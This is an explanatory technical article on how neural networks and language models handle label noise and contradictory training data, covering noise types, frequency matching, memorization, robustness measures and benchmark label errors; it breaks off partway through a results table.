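# Robustness of trained models to label noise and contradictory training data

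## What counts as bad training data, and what training does with it

Some of the examples that neural networks learn from are wrong, such as a photograph of a truck labeled "automobile" or a web page that gives a false date. Label noise means training examples whose given label or answer differs from the correct one, and robustness to label noise is the degree to which a trained network gives correct answers despite such errors. It matters for small image classifiers, where researchers can control every label, and for large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, whose training text nobody could check by hand. Robustness depends heavily on how the errors relate to one another. Independent errors share no pattern, so one wrong answer does not predict the next, while coherent errors all come from one false rule or one bad source.

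### Supervised training and the stages of a language model

In supervised training, a model receives examples, such as photographs, each paired with a label, such as "truck". The model assigns a probability to every possible label for each example, and a loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the given label as a single number. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) in small steps to lower the total loss, often over many passes through the data, without checking whether the labels are true.

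After training, the developers evaluate the model on a held-out test set of examples not used in training. Correct performance on these examples is called generalization. A model that scores well on its training examples but badly on the test set is overfitting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as modelling the noise in the training set along with the signal.

A large language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, so each token is the label for the text before it. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts at a task, and a scorer, often a program that checks the result,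 returns a reward that makes successful attempts more likely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a further 100 billion strengthened the models' coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Training then extended the models to long documents before the three later stages.

Bad data takes a different form at each stage of training. In pretraining, a false sentence on a web page acts as a wrong label because the model is trained to predict the false word. The equivalent in fine-tuning is a bad sample answer, in preference training a judge's misclick, and in reinforcement learning a faulty checker. The stages also depend on one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, stresses that reinforcement learning can reinforce only attempts the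 model already makes.

### Kinds of defect

The simplest defect is a random labeling mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) describes an annotator who, through tiredness or distraction, marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on another. The idealized version is symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Researchers like it because they can generate it at any noise rate, the fraction of training examples with a wrong label.

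People's labeling errors are rarely spread so evenly. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs. This kind of noise is class-dependent, because the true class affects both how likely an error is and which wrong label is given.

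Label errors can also depend on the particular image, which makes the noise instance-dependent. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) lowered the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears faded and the silhouette looked like a black cat. A sharp photograph of the same dog would rarely be labeled a cat.

The CIFAR-10 relabelling shows that real labelling mistakes are far from independent. Each image received three labels, and a single label was wrong about 18% of the time. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a majority vote (with ties broken at random) would have left about 6% of the images mislabelled. The actual figure was 9.03%. Workers tended to mislabel the same images and to choose the same wrong class for them.

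Chew and colleagues write the error in a label as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and a momentary slip. Only the slip behaves like independent noise. Many annotators are likely to misread "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" in the same way, because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage talks. An annotator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it appears, and probably other medical claims too.

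When such a tendency runs through a whole dataset, the errors become coherent. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) describes a case in which annotators often mislabeled non-toxic tweets in African American English as toxic, and models trained on those labels flagged Black authors disproportionately. The models had learned a false rule that fitted the labels and carried over to new tweets, which random errors would not have taught them. When pretraining text contains coherent errors, a model can learn them instead of the truth.

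Contradictory data give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, some pages name Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, and others name Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. A model trained on both has two targets for one prompt. Such conflicts are common even when the question is clear. Liu and Roth cite a study in which Google searches returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. A conflict can also be only apparent. A page about George Washington the president and one about George Washington the jazz trombonist give different occupations, but both are right because they describe different men.

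Selective omission, the removal of training data on a topic or on one side of a question, can make a dataset lopsided even when every remaining sentence is accurate and the noise rate is zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an accidental case in which automatic filters meant to remove hateful text also discard legitimate writing in African American English. Omission in news is less accidental. In a set of 300 annotated articles that Liu and Roth describe, bias through the choice of what to report was more common than bias through loaded words.

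### Disagreement without error

All of this assumes that each example has one correct label, but some examples have none or several. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors, which have invalid causes such as a misread instruction, from human label variation, in which people give different answers for good reasons. Better annotator training and clearer guidelines reduce the errors but not the variation. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples showed disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were simple errors.

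The standard example of an ambiguous image is a photograph that half the annotators call a cat and half call a dog. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that the correct training target is the spread of answers itself. Training classifiers on the full spread, rather than on the majority vote, brought their probabilities about 32% closer to the annotators' on average. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one dataset and stayed level on the other two. These were small classifiers on top of fixed features, so the result is weak evidence about large networks trained from scratch, but it shows that majority voting can discard information. Most datasets keep only one label per example, which makes it impossible to tell whether a second annotator would have agreed.

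### The noise transition matrix

A noise transition matrix T describes class-dependent noise. For classes numbered 1 to K, it is a K-by-K table in which the entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is recorded as class j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Symmetric noise at rate ε puts 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε/(K − 1) everywhere else.

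The three-class example below uses invented figures modeled on the truck and automobile confusion that Wei and colleagues measured, including their workers' preference for "automobile" over "truck".

| True class | Recorded as automobile | Recorded as truck | Recorded as ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Ship | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

With equal numbers of each class, the noise rate is 21%. The matrix for symmetric noise at the same rate would have 0.79 in each diagonal cell and 0.105 in the other six. The noise rate alone does not show how the errors are spread across the wrong classes. Under symmetric noise, a mislabelled truck is as likely to be labelled a ship as an automobile, while in the table fifteen out of sixteen mislabelled trucks are labelled automobiles.

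The diagonal entry is still the largest in every row of the table, so the true class remains the most common label for its own images. This is not always the case in real data. In CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 finer classes, Wei and colleagues found that workers gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the right one, so collecting more labels from the same workers would not correct the mistake.

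A single matrix gives every truck the same probability of receiving each label, so instance-dependent noise needs a separate matrix T(x) for each input x, which is far harder to estimate. The order of the indices also varies between papers. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the recorded label first and the true class second, so its rows are the columns of the table above.

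### Why the best fit matches frequencies

Suppose one input turns up 100 times in the training data, with label A in 60 cases and label B in 40. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, leaving 1 − q for B. The total cross-entropy is

L(q) = −60 ln q − 40 ln(1 − q).

Its slope is −60/q + 40/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives 60(1 − q) = 40q, so q = 0.6. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. The model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the same proportions as in the data.

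The average loss per example is then 0.673. An even split gives a slightly higher loss, 0.693. A model that puts 0.99 on A has a loss of 1.85, even if A is the correct answer, because it is almost certain of A and 40 out of 100 labels disagree.

The same holds for any number of labels. Singh and colleagues use the standard identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between that distribution and the model's probabilities. The model cannot change the entropy, and the divergence falls to zero only when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies. Giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training data is called frequency matching. Early language models did this explicitly. They estimated the chance that one word follows another by dividing the number of times the pair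 occurs by the number of times the first word occurs.

The effect of frequency matching on the output depends on how the system picks its answer. In the example, a classifier that reports its most probable label will still answer A every time, and the 40 B labels will only lower its confidence. A language model that draws its answers at random from its own probabilities will give B two times in five.

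Training with cross-entropy splits probability between two conflicting answers in the same way whether one is a mistake or both are correct. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the German "Ich fange an", which appears in the training data with the translations "I will begin" and "I will start". The model learns to divide the probability between "begin" and "start", and a reader could mistake this split for uncertainty about the translation.

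Trained models come close to this optimum but don't always reach it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why pretraining on cross-entropy should produce calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right. Their example is GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) raise a theoretical concern in *LLM Biases*, which analyses recommendation systems built on the transformer, the network design that language models use, and finds that this design can magnify small differences in frequency into large differences in output.

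### Memorization

The derivation above assumes that the same input appears 100 times, but photographs rarely repeat exactly. If the inputs are 100 slightly different pictures and the network can tell them apart, it can reduce the total loss from 67.3 to zero by assigning probability 1 to A on the sixty pictures labelled A and probability 1 to B on the other forty. It has then fitted every label, including the wrong ones. This is memorization, which means reproducing the label of a particular training example without a rule that yields it.

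Neural networks have enough capacity to memorize random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network scored 85.75% on the test set. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognize the classes or only memorized the training labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every one, and test error rose steadily as the random share grew.

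Memorization is useful for facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays, which a model must either store or guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that even when the pretraining text contains no errors, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear exactly once in that text.

A model can produce a correct output by memorizing or by generalizing, so telling the two apart takes care. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model may repeat the 31 digits because it stored them or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues therefore count information about a text as memorized only if the model holds it and a good general model of such texts would not supply it. To measure how much a model can memorize, they trained models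 on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from. The stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, their models memorized until they reached that capacity, then began to store reusable patterns in place of details of individual texts.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on some 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. Their own largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, so the 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation. Still, unlike a small image classifier, which can memorize every wrong label it receives, a language model in pretraining lacks the capacity to memorize every error, so frequency matching is the better first guess for how it handles a claim that thousands of pages repeat or dispute.

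## How robustness to bad training data is measured

To measure what a network learns from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. Most introduce the errors themselves into a trusted dataset. They can replace correct labels, add wrong ones, or pair each right answer with a wrong one. Each method also changes something besides the noise rate.

### Replacing, adding and pairing

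Researchers usually add label noise by overwriting some of the labels in a dataset of fixed size, as Zhang and colleagues did when they randomized part of CIFAR-10. Each wrong label therefore replaces a correct one. At a noise rate of 80%, only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images still have correct labels, and a network would do worse with so few even if the other 40,000 were removed. To isolate the harm from the errors, one would need to train a second network on only the 10,000 correct examples and compare the two.

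Label noise can be added to a dataset without removing any correctly labeled examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one, with α as high as 100 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The random labels were drawn from all ten classes, including the correct one. At α = 100, one label in every 101 is correct by design and about ten more are correct by chance, so 89% are wrong. With m classes, this noise rate is α/(1 + α) × (1 − 1/m).

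Rolnick and colleagues mostly attached the extra labels to the same images, so that each image appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones. No network can memorize several labels for identical images, so this design could have made the errors look less harmful than they are. To check, they took the mislabeled images from outside a set of 2,500 correctly labeled digits, and the results were essentially the same. The content of the images mattered more. On CIFAR-10, adding mislabeled images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, and adding random static did not noticeably lower it.

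Rolnick and colleagues also tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) at each α and reported the best result. Their curves therefore show performance after retuning, which may be better than performance with a fixed learning rate. They kept the batch size, the number of examples used in each step, at 128, so each step has fewer labels that are correct by design to learn from as α rises. At α = 100, an average batch contains only one or two such labels.

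Pairing right and wrong answers suits language models, whose training text often contains both. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) used a program to generate 5,000 mathematics problems and included each in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Right and wrong solutions were equally frequent and had the same format, so repetition or style cannot explain a model's preference for the right ones.

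This control makes the test less realistic, since real text seldom presents both answers so evenly. Length is another confound, because a longer string tends to have a lower probability. Solutions that followed a false rule were about half a character shorter on average, which tilted the results slightly towards them. Krestnikov therefore repeats the measurement on problems whose solutions have equal length.

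### Human errors and their synthetic copies

In all of these experiments, a program generates the errors. CIFAR-10N, a set of labels collected by Wei and colleagues, contains human errors on CIFAR-10 images whose true classes were already known. Wei and colleagues paid workers a base rate of three cents per ten images and did not use the true labels to accept or reject their work.

Wei and colleagues built five training sets from the three labels per image. Three "random" sets each use one worker's label per image and have noise rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. The "aggregate" set uses the majority vote, which lowers the noise rate to 9.03%. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and has a noise rate of 40.21%. It is a deliberate stress test, because building it requires knowing the correct labels.

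The workers tended to make the same errors here too. All three chose the same wrong class for about 240 images. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened for about three images.

The companion set, CIFAR-100N, has one label per image. Workers first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a finer class within it, with an example picture for each class. They got the fine class wrong 40.20% of the time and the broad group wrong 25.60% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, CIFAR-100 gives "flatfish" as the true class and a worker who chose "man" counts as wrong. A noise rate is only as reliable as the reference labels used to calculate it, and the same problem arises with supposedly wrong answers in mathematics data.

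Wei and colleagues compared human with synthetic noise by computing the transition matrix of each human-labeled set and generating new labels from it. The synthetic copy has the same expected noise rate and the same confusions between classes, but the errors fall on random images within each class. The table shows accuracy on the standard test images after ordinary cross-entropy training.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
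|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.03% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, first random set | 17.23% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.21% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine classes | 40.20% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The same network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original labels. At a noise rate of 9%, synthetic errors therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and human errors lowered it by about five.

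The likely reason is that people mislabel images that look like something else. When Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance, the pattern of errors differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. A blurry truck labeled "automobile" resembles an automobile, so a network can fit the label by slightly moving the boundary between the two classes. Other blurry trucks then end up on the wrong side. The networks also memorized human errors more readily than synthetic ones.

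Methods that work well on synthetic noise can do worse on human errors because their assumptions hold only for synthetic noise. Forward correction, which passes the network's predictions through the transition matrix during training, treats every truck as equally likely to be mislabeled. On the worst set, it scored 7.1 points lower with human errors than with the synthetic copy. Many other methods assume that an example with a high loss is probably mislabeled. However, *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) points out that a hard image may have a correct label and an easy one a wrong label, so a high loss may reflect a bad label, a bad prediction or both. Synthetic noise makes loss-based methods look better because it falls on clear images as often as on ambiguous ones, and a wrong label on a clear image is easy to spot.

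Not every method does worse with human errors. Early-learning regularization, which keeps a network close to its early predictions, did 0.5 to 1.6 points better with them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the difference was at most about 1.3 points in either direction for all eleven methods compared.

Researchers can't choose what causes the errors in human labels. To control the cause, Islam and colleagues degrade images by set amounts and have a pool of classifiers label the results. An optional filter first removes any image that a classifier gets wrong before degradation, so that later disagreement must come from the degradation. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for handling noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets, although they coped with similar noise rates when the errors came from unreliable classifiers.

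Some benchmarks now cover several kinds of noise. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 18 methods for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It uses synthetic noise, the CIFAR-N labels and Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites with labels taken automatically from the surrounding text. Clothing1M is closest to the data that companies collect, but nobody has checked most of its labels, so the commonly cited noise rate of 38% is an estimate from a verified subset.

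### Accuracy, memorization and the frequency-matching baseline

The standard measure of robustness is accuracy on a clean test set, plotted against the noise rate. A flat curve means the errors do little harm to the model's top answer, but it doesn't measure the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. In the earlier example of 60 A labels and 40 B labels, accuracy based on the top answer would miss every B that a language model gives when it samples.

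A second measure is the fraction of wrong labels memorized, or the share of mislabeled training examples for which the network outputs the recorded wrong label. Wei and colleagues count an image as memorized only if the network gives one class a probability above 0.95, and they track correctly and wrongly labeled images separately during training.

Counting how often a network reproduces the wrong labels in its training data does not show whether it memorized those examples or learned a false rule. A network that outputs "automobile" for a mislabeled truck may have memorized that picture, or it may have learned to classify all trucks of that kind as automobiles. Only testing it on new trucks can show which happened.

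For contradictory data, the natural baseline is frequency matching, which means giving each answer as often as it appears in the training text. If one correct answer and K wrong ones all appear equally often, a model that does this is correct 1/(K + 1) of the time, or 50% for one wrong answer, 33% for two and 20% for four. Studies should report how far a model's accuracy is above or below this baseline. A model that is correct 40% of the time is about seven percentage points above the baseline when K is 2 and ten points below it when K is 1.

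### Pair accuracy and the correct share

Studies of contradictory text have commonly used pair accuracy, the fraction of comparisons in which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a particular wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this measure can indicate a strong preference for the truth where none exists.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of five false answers 0.1. The correct answer is five times as likely as any one false answer, so pair accuracy is 100%, but the false answers together are as likely as the correct one. With ten false answers at 0.05 each, the correct answer would be ten times as likely as any one of them, but the model would be no more truthful because their total probability would still be 0.5.

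This issue arises even when the training text contains only one wrong solution to each problem. Unless a model has memorized which error appeared in which problem, it spreads the half of its probability that goes to wrong solutions across all the errors that could have occurred. Pair accuracy compares the correct solution with only one of these wrong solutions.

The correct share avoids this by adding up all the false answers:

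correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … + P(falseₙ)).

Here n is the number of different wrong answers the error-generating program could have produced for the problem. In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, which equals the frequency-matching baseline.

Krestnikov withdrew a claim because it held under one measure but not another. In a test of very small models, replacing a single false rule per problem type with two false rules assigned at random raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. The first version of Krestnikov's paper treated this increase as its main evidence that models favor the truth when they cannot predict which false rule applies. But the correct share in the same models barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. A larger model, with 86 million parameters, trained on random errors had a pair accuracy of 87.4% but a correct share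 of only 59.0%.

Pair accuracy is still useful because it shows how a model ranks the answers. In the five-answer example, a system would be right every time if it always output its most probable answer, but wrong half the time if it sampled.

The correct share can be measured only if someone can list every false answer, which is feasible for a program that makes arithmetic errors but rarely for ordinary prose. Krestnikov also tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with the names swapped. Even a paragraph with a single name had about 2,800 possible false versions, and a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the true version just 5.6% of the total.

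Small models also assign probability to strings they never saw in training. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models only on correct solutions, where the share should be 100%. The share was 99.7% for the model with 86 million parameters but 64.1% for one with 3.5 million. A small model may therefore fall below the baseline simply because it has not learned the arithmetic.

The share is also relative to the listed answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the listed false answers a combined probability of 1%, the share is 50%, even though 98% of the model's answers would be something else.

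### Consistency after training

All these measures use one wording of a question at a time, but a model trained on contradictory data might give one answer to "Who runs Amazon Web Services?" and another to "Who is the chief executive of AWS?" To measure agreement across paraphrases, the researcher asks the same question in several wordings and calculates the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If four of five wordings produce Matt Garman and one produces Andy Jassy, six of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 60%.

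*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites sharp drops in benchmark scores after small changes to the phrasing of questions. High agreement between a model's answers to different phrasings doesn't prove that they are accurate, since a model that always gives the same answer would score 100% even if that answer were wrong.

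Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), keeps the question fixed and looks at the spread of answers. The researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the fraction of the probability in each group and the sum runs over the groups. If every answer means the same thing, H is zero. If six of ten sampled answers name Garman and four name Jassy, H is 0.67. Grouping by meaning matters because "Garman" and "It's Matt Garman" would otherwise count as a disagreement. It also puts "I will begin" and "I will start", from the earlier translation example, in one group.

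Augenstein's group used semantic entropy with DynamicQA, a dataset of questions about three kinds of fact. Static facts have one answer, temporal facts change over time, and disputable facts depend on point of view. The training data should contain more conflicting answers about temporal and disputable facts, so the group expected models to show more internal conflict about them.

They also tested how much a model's output shifted when the prompt included a passage contradicting its answer. These passages shifted answers more easily for static facts than for changeable ones, and a fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance better than how well known the fact was. Augenstein concludes that the field needs new measures of conflict inside a model.

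Semantic entropy can be the same for a model trained many times on two conflicting answers and a model that is guessing between them, so it can't distinguish conflict from ignorance. Neither entropy nor paraphrase agreement shows whether a model uses a claim when it reasons about something else, which is a central question for implanted claims.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Measures of accuracy assume that the test labels are right. If the errors in a test set are independent of a model's own mistakes, they do little damage to comparisons. Let a be a model's true accuracy, ε the rate of symmetric noise in the test labels and K the number of classes. The measured accuracy is then

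a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1).

With ten classes and 10% of the test labels wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85.6% and one with 90% scores 81.1%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. Coherent errors can reverse the order, because a model that has learned the same false rule as the annotators has its wrong answers marked correct.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five online workers reviewed each flagged example selected for checking. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection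 of sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 5.8%. Experts who also reviewed unflagged images found enough further errors to put the ImageNet rate closer to 20%.

Correcting the test labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the ranking on the mislabeled images alone nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network that ranked first on those images by the original labels, fell to 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labeled images at random to imitate a noisier test set. Once the originally mislabeled images made up 9% of the set, up from 2.9%, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

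None of the models had trained on these test images, so they could not have memorized the wrong labels. The larger networks appear to have learned patterns in the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the reversal may also have arisen because researchers had chosen newer network designs for their scores on the uncorrected test. The way images were selected for correction may also account for part of the reversal. The procedure used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet errors, and each corrected label was the alternative it proposed. This favors models with similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

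Later audits have turned to the benchmarks for language models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They borrowed a formula from exam design for the chance that a test-taker of ability θ matches the answer key:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The weakest test-takers match the key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0. If d = 0 fits better, models agree with the key less as they become more capable, and the key is probably wrong.

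A language model combined the opinions of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys. This check therefore shares the method's assumption that strong models are usually right. Land and Bikel traced some of the errors to older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without checking, which can repeat one mistake consistently across many test questions. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that it had trained on overlapping data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

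Estimates of how common benchmark errors are depend on what counts as an error and who decides. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7%. That figure includes unclear instructions and broken test software as well as wrong answers. When the agent's findings on one benchmark were compared with the maintainers' own list of repairs, 58% matched strictly and 71% matched at least in part, although some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

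*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited a test of medical calculations and flagged 26.6% of the answers as likely errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked suspicious items among about 8,500 human preference judgements, and one AI judge confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

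Several of these audits changed the overall rankings. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged, the order of models shifted and average scores on two benchmarks for coding and computer use rose by nearly 10%. Land and Bikel cite an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that found enough errors to reorder the models. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites another in which corrections reordered methods for turning questions into database queries. Errors matter more as scores approach the maximum. If 6% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 94%, and any model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers.

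## Why independent labelling errors cancel out

A network can learn to classify correctly from data in which most labels are wrong, provided the errors aren't concentrated in one wrong class. Independent errors are spread across the wrong classes, so the correct label can be the most common one even when only a small minority of labels are correct.

### The threshold for symmetric noise

With K classes and symmetric noise at rate ε, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one as long as

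1 − ε > ε/(K − 1),

which rearranges to ε < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the threshold is 90%. At a noise rate of 80%, the correct label has a probability of 0.20 and each wrong label about 0.089, so the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other. With two classes the threshold is only 50%, because every error falls on the same wrong label. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 99.9%.

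Ambiguous images have the same threshold. If an image belongs to class k with probability p_k, then under symmetric noise it receives the label k with probability

q_k = (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) p_k + ε/(K − 1).

Below the threshold the bracket is positive, so the classes keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink. At 80% noise with ten classes, the bracket is 0.11. An image that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4 gets the label "cat" 15.6% of the time and "dog" 13.3% of the time.

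Detecting a lead that small takes many labels. Even for an unambiguous image, ten labels at 80% noise give the correct class an expected lead of 1.1 labels over any particular wrong class, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a wrong class often gets the most labels. With 1,000 labels, the expected lead is 111 and the standard deviation is 17. Independent errors cancel out in the sense that the lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the random fluctuations grow only with its square root.

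Most photographs have only one label, so a network has to pool labels from similar images. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found that the output probabilities of trained image classifiers were close to the mix of labels on nearby training images, and that the networks tended to choose the most common of those labels. When they redrew 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random from all ten classes, the correct class typically got a probability of about 0.73, which was the share of labels that were still correct. This is another case of frequency matching, so the errors cancel out in the network's top answer but still lower the probability it assigns to that answer.

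### What the theory guarantees

In 1988, Angluin and Laird proved an early version of this result for two classes. They showed that, given enough examples, a learner can simply pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels (*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026).

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends a two-class result to neural networks and any number of classes. Its theorem applies to a network that is L1-consistent, meaning that as the training set grows, the average total gap between its probabilities and the true frequencies of the noisy labels shrinks to zero. If the noise is symmetric and its rate is below (K − 1)/K, the error of such a network approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, without anyone needing to know the noise rate or correct for it. This is because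 the network's outputs converge to the q_k as the training set grows, and by the formula above, the largest q_k belongs to the same class as the largest p_k.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, since the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the noise must be symmetric, and the result holds only in the limit of infinite data. Earlier theorems establish consistency for certain networks. Some of these have more parameters than training examples, but for them the theorems require suitable starting values, step sizes and numbers of steps. Priebe and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate neared 90%. But they made only three passes through MNIST and ten through CIFAR-10, which gave the networks little time to memorize wrong labels.

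Theorists have disagreed about whether cross-entropy is robust. Many proofs of robustness rely on a loss function whose values for all K labels add up to a constant, and cross-entropy lacks this property. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that the property is unnecessary for symmetric noise, and that a family of training objectives that includes cross-entropy has the same (K − 1)/K threshold.

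How evenly the errors must be spread depends on whether the images are ambiguous. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that if every image clearly belongs to one class, the correct label only has to be the most common one for that image, however unevenly the errors are spread over the other classes. If images can be ambiguous, the guarantee holds in every case only when the errors for each image are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Otherwise, errors that favour one wrong class could make it the most common label when two classes are almost equally likely. For two classes with unequal noise rates, Priebe and colleagues quote a formula that gives a final error of twice the achievable minimum at rates of 10% and 30%.

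### Up to 100 random labels for each correct one

Rolnick and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question before the proof for neural networks appeared. The table shows their results for the largest α they tried on each dataset, where α is again the number of randomly labeled images per correctly labeled one. The value of α and the number of classes determine the shares of correct and wrong labels.

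| Dataset | Network | α | Correct labels | Each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | about 91% |
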